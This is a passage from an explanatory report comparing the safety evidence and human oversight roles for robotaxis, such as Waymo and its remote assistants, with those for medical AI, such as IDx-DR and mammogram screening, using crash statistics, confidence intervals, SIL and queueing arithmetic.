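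The UN's new rules require an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's 2024 Act has nearly the same test. An older UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, defines such a driver numerically. When another car cuts in, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The ADS must avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. The method suits a test with a defined manoeuvre, but nobody records how many miles competent and careful people drive, so crash statistics have to use a different baseline.

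### Crash rates for driverless cars and people

The most thorough independent comparison covers only Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

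Those figures come to 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, but there were only three such crashes, so the interval (0.38 to 3.69) is too wide to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than people.

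Waymo's own *Safety Impact* has newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 85% to 99% for that reduction, if the benchmark is right.

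The main dispute is over which human drivers to use for comparison. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that crashing less than people does not make a vehicle "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the study. Waymo replies that a comparison with all drivers shows the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. Based on the study's confidence interval, careful drivers would have to crash at less than 40% of the average rate before the study no longer showed an advantage for Waymo. That is possible, so the result does not prove that Waymo meets the UN's test.

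An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and almost as large a reduction (90%) compared with human drivers in the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Empty cars are a bigger problem for comparisons of injuries. About half the Waymo cars in the independent study's crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers several companies, found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of comparable human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They do not affect the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes.

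The companies also write the crash reports themselves. Jang sorted them with a language model, which classed 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as too minor to report because the narratives never mentioned the police. Teoh's team read narratives from the same source and may have missed some crashes for the same reason. But police were involved in only 68% of the crashes the team considered reportable, which suggests its count could also be too high.

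A buyer can learn little from these results about other fleets or other roads. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for such a study, and its human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison leaves out the freeway driving that California has now stopped. Other systems may also perform much worse. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software also classed as Level 4, in simulation and on a test track. It had about 3 vehicle crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and passed 6 of 14 tests of driving competence.

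### Miles needed to show a low death rate

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, which makes them much harder to compare. The human drivers in the independent study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about one every 45 million miles. If an ADS had the same rate, its chance of driving *n* million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*n*/45). This chance falls to 5% at about 136 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive that far without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one.

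A fleet would have to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that the rate is at most half the human one would take 272 million such miles, and showing that it is at most a tenth would take nearly 1.4 billion. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the first requirement to about 215 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

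These calculations also assume that the fleet and its roads stay the same. Waymo keeps updating its software and adding cities, so its record covers several versions of the system. If a regulator demanded the full mileage for every update, it would never approve one in time. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on simulation, track tests and the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

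### Missed disease and false alarms in medicine

A medical test can miss a disease or flag a healthy person, and regulators count these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A manufacturer can usually raise one, while lowering the other, by changing how strong a sign must be before the software flags a patient. The right balance depends on the consequences of each error, so the FDA judges a device's benefits and risks together.

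The best-known example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind that decision.

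The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours' training. The researchers compared the software's gradings with those of an expert reading centre that had better images. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. The software detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After a statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

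Both results exceeded the thresholds agreed in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true figure is above the threshold. It didn't have to, because the formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75% and specificity 77.5%, which the software passed comfortably. A contract that sets a threshold should specify whether the measured value or the whole confidence interval has to exceed it.

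In the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA identified missed disease as the main risk but considered it tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat screening gives further chances to find it. The agency also expected annual eye examinations to find the disease in some of the patients the device missed. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended examination schedule, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, which weakens this last argument. But poor attendance is also the best argument for the device, since it can reach patients who would otherwise have no examination.

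The number of errors a clinic will see depends on how common the disease is among its patients. The trial deliberately recruited some people at high risk. Of the 500 who joined without that selection, 97 (about 19%) had the disease. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients at two prevalences, one close to 19% and the other half as high.

| Per 10,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
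|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 1,744 | 872 |
| Missed | 256 | 128 |
| False alarms | 744 | 837 |
| Correctly cleared | 7,256 | 8,163 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 70% | 51% |

At 20% prevalence, an eye clinic would have to see 2,488 people to find 1,744 cases. At 10%, with the same software, about half the appointments would be for false alarms. The software would miss an estimated 256 cases at 20% prevalence, with a range of 176 to 364 based on the confidence interval for sensitivity. If it could not read the images of 3.9% of patients, as in the trial, the clinic would also have to deal with about 390 such patients.

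The trial is old by today's standards, and its figures are not the best such software can achieve. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt, a competing system, reached a sensitivity of 95.7% over 30,405 screening episodes in England. At a prevalence of 20%, it would miss 86 cases in 10,000 patients. The comparison is only rough because the two studies differed in their patients and reference standards.

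### Comparing the three units

The industries accept very different error rates. If IDx-DR were a safety function in a factory, it would fail 12.8% of the time when needed, which is too often even for SIL 1. The FDA could accept this rate because most patients the system misses can be tested again before they lose their sight, and because the alternative was often no test. A factory has less reason to accept it, because a single failure can injure a worker in front of a moving robot arm, and the factory could use a fence instead.

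For driving, converting crashes per mile to crashes per hour requires an assumption about speed. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles comes to about 3 per million hours, which would fall in the SIL 1 band. Waymo's own rate would fall in the SIL 2 band. But crash rates include other people's mistakes and leave out dangerous failures that hurt nobody. For example, a functional safety engineer would count it as a dangerous failure when the Austin taxi passed a school bus that had its stop arms out, but the incident would add nothing to a crash rate.

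The units also differ in how they account for the people involved. An industrial calculation includes a separate figure for the operator, which an auditor can challenge. A fleet's crash rate measures the cars and the remote workers together, so it cannot show how well the remote workers perform. In screening, the accuracy threshold largely determines how much work is left for people, because each flagged patient needs an appointment and someone to make sure it happens.

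### Turning a model's accuracy into a SIL

A factory that wants the robot cell's camera to replace its laser scanner would need to show that an image-recognition model meets a SIL or performance level. This is arguably possible, because accuracy and SIL both concern probabilities of failure. An engineer who knows how often people approach and how often the model misses them can calculate dangerous failures per hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes connecting accuracy and SIL as a key goal of safety assurance, on the condition that developers demonstrate the required performance in a defined operating environment.

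Factories change after testing ends, and one response is to keep measuring. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) discusses SafeML, a method that uses statistics to detect shifts in incoming data, estimates how much performance may have dropped, and can bring in a person.

The opposing argument is that a SIL involves more than a failure rate. ABB, a supplier of industrial control systems, lists two further requirements: an architecture that tolerates enough hardware faults, and evidence that the function's design methods were good enough to keep mistakes out. ZVEI makes a similar point about performance levels, which also depend on how well the system detects its own faults and prevents a single cause from disabling several parts at once. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

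The standard's hourly figures also describe random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, whereas a model's errors are systematic because the same image produces the same miss. If the model can't recognise someone crouching in a grey overall, it may miss that worker every time, even if its average accuracy is high, and adding a second camera with the same model would not help much.

The amount of testing needed depends on the mode. In low-demand mode, 300 independent and realistic trials without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Thousands of video frames of the same worker would not count as independent trials. In high-demand or continuous mode, showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours takes 3 million hours without one, or 342 years for one cell and one year for 342 identical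 cells.

Measured accuracy could therefore support a modest claim for a function that rarely has to act, if the design process also meets the standard. Few companies could collect enough evidence for a camera that has to detect people all day at performance level d, and high average accuracy would still not protect the worker in the grey overall. The factory would do better to keep the laser scanner and base its claim on that.

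## Assigning people to automated vehicles

A taxi driver does more than drive. The driver also decides whether the weather is too bad to go out, helps a passenger who feels ill, talks to the police after a crash and moves the car when it is in the way. An ADS takes over the steering and braking, but the company has to give the other jobs to somebody. It also has to decide who steps in when the ADS can't cope. A service that removes its driver in stages tends to fill these posts, roughly in this order:

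| Post | What the person may command | Time available | Usual qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver or safety monitor | Every control from the driver's seat; from the passenger seat, little more than a stop | A second or so | Driving licence and company training |
| Fallback user | Every control, once the ADS asks | Normally at least ten seconds under the UN's lane-keeping rule | Driving licence |
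| Remote assistant | Answers, approvals and suggested paths | Seconds | Licence, clean driving record, company tests |
| Remote driver | Steering, brakes and acceleration, within a speed limit | A fraction of a second once the car moves | Licence and practice at the wheel |
| Incident responder | Where a stopped car goes, who tows it, what the police and passengers hear | Seconds to make contact, longer to clear the road | Experience as a remote assistant, plus special training |
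| Accountable manager | Restricting or halting the fleet | Minutes in an emergency | Whatever the licence or permit demands |

### People in the vehicle

The test driver has the most power of anyone on the list and gets no warning before having to use it. That makes the job hard to do well, as a fatal crash involving an Uber test car showed in 2018. Some companies move this person to the passenger seat before removing them from the car. Tesla started its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, who had no steering wheel or pedals.

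A company may also have to put people back behind the wheel. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that when California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, the company paused driverless freeway rides in every city but kept testing on freeways "with specialists behind the wheel".

The fallback user is normally the car's owner, so no employer selects or trains them, and any safeguards have to be in the vehicle and its approval rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council to tighten the handover in the new UN rules. Before the ADS gives up control, the user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the request. The car would suspend any film or game it had been offering, but this would not affect the user's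 own phone. If too little time remained for a handover, the ADS would bring the car to a stop instead.

In some vehicles, neither role is possible. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government allowed Zoox, an Amazon company, to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel, once it has state and local approval. Nobody on board can take over, so any human help has to come from outside the vehicle.

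### Remote assistants

The fullest public descriptions of the assistant's job are in letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that the company's driverless trucks must stay safe even if no assistant replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is a sensible test for any such arrangement, because an assistant whose late reply would make the vehicle dangerous is doing part of the driving, regardless of job title.

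Assistants' work varies between companies. A Motional vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends its proposed plan to an assistant, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They take a separate test for each type of request, and the software sends them only the types they have passed. Zoox's staff, unlike Waymo's, monitor the fleet as well as answering requests.

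Waymo requires applicants to have five years of clean driving history and tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition. It retrains its assistants every six months and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. Motional's training takes about 60 days. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against an industry best practice and, according to Waymo's letter, confirmed that the programme followed it. TÜV SÜD also examined whether the work was assistance and not remote driving. The audit took place before the Austin school bus incident, so it is evidence that Waymo had a proper training process but not that the assistants' answers were reliable.

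### Remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows staff to steer a car remotely. It allows this as a last resort because a car stuck in a bad place would otherwise wait for a technician or the emergency services. According to Tesla's letter, the software checks the connection quality before accepting commands. Without taking direct control, staff can also nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its route.

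The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's upper limit of 10 mph, a car would travel about 1.3 metres in that time, which is enough to matter next to a pedestrian. Tesla did not disclose its delay, so outsiders can't judge whether 10 mph is a cautious limit.

Germany has gone further than Tesla, which uses remote driving as a last resort. Since December 2025, Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads in a five-year trial, under an ordinance by which the remote operator counts as the driver.

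### Incident response and the power to stop the fleet

Waymo gives its most difficult remote work to an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States. The team responds to collisions, talks to the police and passengers, arranges towing and collects data for regulators. The company designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash.

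The Waymo car that struck a child, however, stopped in its traffic lane and moved to the kerb after an assistant gave it directions, according to the NTSB. Moving a car after it has hit somebody calls for judgment, because the car may be blocking an ambulance or the injured person may still be beside or under it. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged them, without any human telling it to move. The response team should therefore know when to keep a car from moving, as well as how to order it to move.

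None of these people can decide that the service has become unsafe. That decision needs a manager with the authority both to halt the fleet and to refuse to restart it. Waymo's freeway service shows why the authority to refuse a restart matters. After incidents in May 2026, the company paused freeway rides and made corrections, then gradually resumed the rides from late July. Its cars kept entering construction zones, and in November the regulator stopped the freeway rides. An operator should write down in advance what evidence would justify a restart and who can refuse one.

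### How the law defines these posts

Germany's 2021 law requires a *technical supervisor*, who must be an individual, not a company, and who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must signal in good time that it needs a decision. The vehicle's keeper, normally the taxi company, must make sure somebody performs these duties. The 2022 implementing ordinance required supervisors to have a driving licence, the manufacturer's training and an unusually high qualification, either an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a relevant field.

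Britain's Automated Vehicles Act instead gives such duties to a company, the licensed operator. The licence will depend on the company's reputation, finances and ability to do the job. The Act leaves detailed rules on staff to later regulations. To hold senior management accountable, it provides for a nominated individual who answers for the safety information the company gives and can be prosecuted if that information is false or incomplete.

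The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles say most about what a person may command. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an *on-board operator* and a *remote intervention operator*, who may do the same things from outside when it is safe:

- switch the ADS on or off
- ask the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop
- confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary
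- after such a stop, ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h
- change the route or stopping points, or help passengers.

Neither operator may drive. Waymo's 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road would probably fit the fourth item if the ADS kept control of the movement. Tesla's direct control would not fit any of the items. The definition sets no qualification for either operator, and the regulation leaves the safety of day-to-day operation to national law. The regulation also defines a *transport service operator*, the company that provides the rides.

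The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets Europe's clearest rule on named responsibility, for automated valet parking, where vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h. The operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation and designate the people responsible. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements.

California regulates mainly through the permit holder. Zoox trains its remote staff in line with a section of the state's driverless permit rules, and Nuro reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Under a 2024 state law, companies have also had duties towards the emergency services since July 2026. Each driverless car needs a two-way voice link to a remote human operator, and the company must keep a telephone line open for officials.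 If officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the company must direct its cars away within two minutes.

The German design makes it easiest to find out who approved a particular manoeuvre. It would be expensive for a large fleet, which would need many engineers to answer questions that mostly require good eyesight and common sense. Britain's approach lets the operator match people to tasks, but the regulator then has to inspect the organisation thoroughly. A company planning to work in both countries would do well to start with a list of commands like the EU's and specify the qualification each one requires.

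### What the UN rules leave open

The new UN rules will not settle these differences soon. In a paper described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), WMG, an engineering research group at the University of Warwick, counted 19 mentions of "remote" in the draft regulation. The draft defined only one of the terms, remote termination. In May the UN working group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version had not addressed (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

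The rules still rely on remote staff in places. An automated driving system must have a strategy for obeying a police officer who waves it to the side of the road, and a proposal for the accompanying guidance would let manufacturers meet this requirement through remote intervention. A manufacturer could therefore meet a driving requirement by using a person whose training and workload the regulation does not specify.

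According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has proposed four categories for the second version: remote assistance; remote driving; remote fleet management, which means observing without driving; and remote termination, which disables the ADS until somebody lifts the order. The first step would be to agree on definitions without adding requirements. Requirements might follow, including rules for how a vehicle must behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

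Work on the second version is planned to run until at least 2028. In the United States, NHTSA plans a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. He asked what remote staff may do, how often they intervene, where they work, what licences they hold and how long messages take. He also asked about drug testing, security, logging, training, internal policies and any crash or near miss in which remote help played a part.

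| Company | Location of remote staff | Driving licence | One-way delay in milliseconds | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Withheld | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140; 500 at worst | None |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | None |
| Nuro | US | US | 200 | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Withheld | Up to 10 mph |
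| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | None; 2 mph prompt, unused outside training |
| Zoox | US | US | 333 at worst | None |

None of the seven companies disclosed the frequency of requests. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of its ADS, which resolves most requests on its own. That is a fair objection to using the number as a score, but it doesn't justify withholding the number from regulators and the public when it could be reported with the share resolved. Waymo also called its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, although the same letter gave both figures needed to calculate it.

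Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The change suggests that its vehicles have become better at passing obstacles, but because these figures are percentages, they do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

The answers about past incidents were the weakest. Motional wrote that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Aurora repeated that its staff do not drive, Tesla did not answer the question, and May Mobility and Waymo treated the information as confidential. Waymo's reply is dated 17 February, five weeks after one of its remote assistants gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The public learned of that mistake from the NTSB two weeks after Waymo's reply.

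Markey's report criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose messages take two-thirds longer to arrive. The extra 100 milliseconds is small compared with the seconds a remote assistant needs to look and reply, and the scene may change in those seconds wherever the assistant is. The objection about licences is stronger, because a licensing exam tests knowledge of local rules, and most countries have no rule that traffic must stop for a school bus. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in American road rules, but a buyer has to trust that the training is good.

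### How many assistants a fleet needs

In February, Waymo had about 70 assistants, including its Event Response Team, on duty for 3,000 vehicles. By the end of November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, and weekly rides had risen from 400,000 to more than 500,000. At the February ratio, the larger fleet would need about 105 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per vehicle as the ADS improves, so the actual number may be lower.

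The ratio is a poor guide to whether that is enough. What matters is the workload:

*assistants busy on average = vehicles on the road × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours*

In February, Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. At an average of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment. Waymo does not publish how often cars request help or how long assistants spend on each request. If each moving car sends 1.5 requests an hour and each request takes an assistant 45 seconds, the fleet would send 2,400 requests an hour and keep 30 assistants busy on average.

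Thirty people would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits before anyone picks up a request:

| Assistants on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 31 | 36 seconds |
| 32 | 14 seconds |
| 35 | 2.6 seconds |
| 40 | 0.2 seconds |

Adding a few people shortens waits greatly when the team is almost fully busy, but hardly at all once it has spare capacity. A company that cuts its team from 35 to 31 saves little money and makes cars wait fourteen times as long. Staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness, so seventy positions need about 300 people.

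The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the request rate, which Waymo withheld. If each request takes 45 seconds to handle, 70 people could answer at most 5,600 an hour, or 3.5 for each moving car. The true rate could be far lower, particularly as some of the 70 deal with incidents instead of routine questions.

### When many cars ask at once

The calculation assumes that each car's requests are independent of other cars' requests. In the San Francisco power cut, they had the same cause. Suppose the fleet in the example has 40 assistants on duty, enough to make waiting negligible on a normal day. They can handle 3,200 requests an hour. If 300 cars are in the part of the city without power, each reaches a dark traffic light every five minutes, and half of those encounters produce a request for confirmation, the power cut adds 1,800 requests an hour to the usual 2,400, for a total of 4,200.

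The team falls behind by 1,000 requests an hour. After half an hour, 500 cars are waiting for help, and a new request takes more than nine minutes to reach the front of the queue. Cars in other cities wait too if they share the assistants. In practice, some cars would resolve their requests themselves, but stationary cars would also block one another and produce new requests that take longer to handle.

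In this example, an operator could hire enough people for such a day, since 53 assistants could just keep up. That would be unrealistic if twice as many cars were affected and all of them requested help at every light, which would take 90 people on top of the usual 30. It is better to reduce the number of requests. After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. An operator can also put urgent requests first, reserve some staff for incidents, and set a queue length at which a manager must tell the cars to pull over. The manager should do this while the roads are still clear enough for the cars to pull over.

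Under its plan, Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and will move sessions to another centre, call in more staff or reduce the number of vehicles available. When every centre is full, only reducing the number of vehicles still works.

### The school bus in Austin

There was no obvious shortage of staff when a Waymo car passed a school bus in January, since an assistant did respond to the car's query. According to the NTSB, the street had five lanes and no central barrier, and the Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Before the assistant replied, three cars passed in the lane beside the bus and a fourth passed in the lane beside the Waymo. The car behind the Waymo then followed it past the bus, making six vehicles in all.

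The traffic may have made the bus look inactive to someone watching on a screen, but the preliminary account does not cover what the assistant could see or how long the reply took. The assistant worked in the United States, so the case does not support the objection about overseas staff. The assistant also only had to say whether the signals were active, so better knowledge of Texas traffic rules might not have helped.

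The remote reply explains this incident but may not explain the others. Austin's school district reported another on 14 January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. On 9 November NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the December 2025 recall had fixed the defect, in which cars slow or stop for a bus and then pass it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle.

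St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta have recorded six, while Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report may take 12 to 24 months from the start of its investigation, so its finding on the cause may not come before 2027.

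### Whether a vehicle can reject bad advice

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox put it most strongly, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

Whether an ADS can catch bad advice depends on the kind of advice. It can check a suggested path against its sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist. Waymo has published a video in which its car delays a suggested route to avoid a cyclist, and the company tests this ability with every software release. The Austin case does not contradict this limited claim, since the car's path was physically clear.

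An answer to a question is harder to check. The ADS sends a question when its own estimate is uncertain, so it has no firm estimate to compare with the reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car stops for 1,000 buses whose signals are 90% likely to be active, based on its camera data, and that assistants who are asked whether the signals are active answer correctly 98% of the time. Of the 900 buses with active signals, assistants will wrongly clear 18. They will correctly clear 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 "No" replies, or 16%, would send the car past a bus that was loading children, even though assistants answer only 2% of all questions wrongly.

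The ADS could reject such a reply only if its designers had programmed it to require more certainty before passing a school bus than before passing, say, a parked van. Asking a second assistant would help if the two judged independently. Both would then be wrong for about one in 2,500 buses with active signals, and when both answered "No", they would be wrong less than once in 250 times. But two people looking at the same poor camera image might well make the same mistake, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

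German law requires a vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre specified by its technical supervisor if it would endanger people, and to bring itself to a safe stop instead. This rule would be useful elsewhere, but a vehicle that treats the bus as inactive will not detect the danger. For questions like the one in Austin, it would be safer if a single reply could keep the car waiting but never send it past the bus. The car would then occasionally wait behind an empty bus for a minute longer than necessary.

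## Assigning people to medical AI

In much of Europe, breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, they confer or a third radiologist decides. Hospitals can now give some of this work to software, but the more they give it, the fewer of its mistakes a person will see in time.

### Five ways to divide the work

| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who hears the result | Who may overrule it |
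|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader that advises | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician, in every case |
| Sorts cases by urgency | Software sets the order; a clinician makes the diagnosis | The radiologist or an on-call specialist | The radiologist, who can read any case early |
| Replaces one of two readers | The remaining reader, plus another person if reader and software disagree | Both of those people | Whoever settles the disagreement |
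| Clears normal cases alone | Software for the cleared cases; a clinician for the rest | The referring doctor | The referring doctor, by asking for a human reading |
| Diagnoses or renews prescriptions | Software, within set limits | The patient, and the specialist or pharmacist who acts next | A clinician, if the patient, the pharmacist or the software asks for one |

Software that sorts scans by urgency can delay a diagnosis even though a clinician still reads every scan. If a radiologist reads ten scans an hour and the software moves 12 others ahead of a scan whose bleed it has missed, that patient waits 72 minutes longer. A maximum waiting time for unflagged scans would limit the harm. Software that sends alerts without reordering the list is less risky. In 2018 the FDA authorised stroke software from Viz.ai that looks for a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist by phone.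 The radiologist still reads the scans in the usual order, so a patient whose blockage the software misses waits no longer than before.

If software replaces one of the two radiologists who read each scan, the hospital needs a rule for disagreements. Letting the remaining radiologist dismiss the software's flags would be quick, but it would make the software merely advisory again. Sending every disagreement to another radiologist prevents the first from overruling the software alone, but uses up some of the time saved.

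When software clears normal cases alone, nobody looks at those images. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on its own the chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormalities. It passes the others to a radiologist. Unless the hospital rereads a sample of the cleared images, it may discover a missed abnormality only when the patient returns ill. If one cleared image in 500 contained a missed abnormality, a radiologist would have to reread about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

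When software makes a diagnosis on its own, people still do the work before and after the diagnosis. With IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, clinic staff take the photographs and arrange the follow-up. The FDA later cleared two competitors for the same kind of screening, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

### The safety posts behind the clinician

Individual radiologists are unlikely to notice a slow fall in the software's accuracy, so other people have to watch for it.

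Under Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, every manufacturer needs a *person responsible for regulatory compliance*. This person must have either four years' experience in device regulation or quality management, or one year's experience and a relevant degree, for example in medicine, law or engineering. They make sure the company checks devices before release, keeps the technical documentation current, monitors products after sale and reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The company may not penalise them for doing the job properly. A small firm can use someone from outside the company who is permanently available.

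None of this requires clinical experience. In England, two NHS standards address that by requiring a clinical safety officer at both the manufacturer of a health IT system (DCB0129) and the organisation that deploys it (DCB0160). Each officer must be a registered clinician who knows risk management. Each organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what controls exist, and a safety case, which its officer approves. NHS England published versions of both standards in 2018 and has since been reviewing them, so a buyer should check which revision applies and name it in the contract. A manufacturer that sells in the EU and to the NHS in England needs both the compliance person and the safety officer.

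Some decisions belong to neither officer. Hospitals usually have a governance committee decide which patients the software may assess, how many people read each image, and how far accuracy can fall before the hospital switches the software off. In their head-scan example, Gaube and colleagues count the time allocated for reviewing outputs and the channel between front-line and senior radiologists as parts of the oversight arrangement. A committee that approves the software without providing either leaves that arrangement incomplete.

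### One hazard on its way to the clinician

Suppose, with invented figures, that mammogram software gives unreliably low risk scores to women with breast implants. The manufacturer discovers this in testing and adds a detector that withholds the score when it recognises an implant. The detector recognises implants in 95% of the women who have them. Of 10,000 women screened, 200 have implants, so ten still get an unreliable score.

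The manufacturer's safety officer enters those ten in the hazard log as a remaining risk. The compliance person makes sure the technical documentation and user instructions describe this risk. According to the instructions, hospitals should record implants at check-in so that the software sends those patients' images to two readers.

The hospital's safety officer then checks whether this control works locally and finds that the booking system never passes the implant field to the software. Until an engineer fixes the connection, the committee orders two human readings for every woman whose implant the radiographer records, whatever her score. If radiographers overlook one implant in ten, about one of the ten women still reaches a single radiologist with a falsely reassuring score. That radiologist has instructions to ignore the score on any image that shows an implant and to ask for a second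 reading.

Without the hospital's check, the radiologist would have faced ten such images instead of one, even though the manufacturer's paperwork looked complete. Information also has to get back to the manufacturer. A radiologist who finds a score on an implant image tells the hospital's officer, who tells the manufacturer's officer. The compliance person then decides whether to report it to the authorities. If the radiologist only corrects the image, the manufacturer never learns how often its detector fails.

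### The MASAI trial

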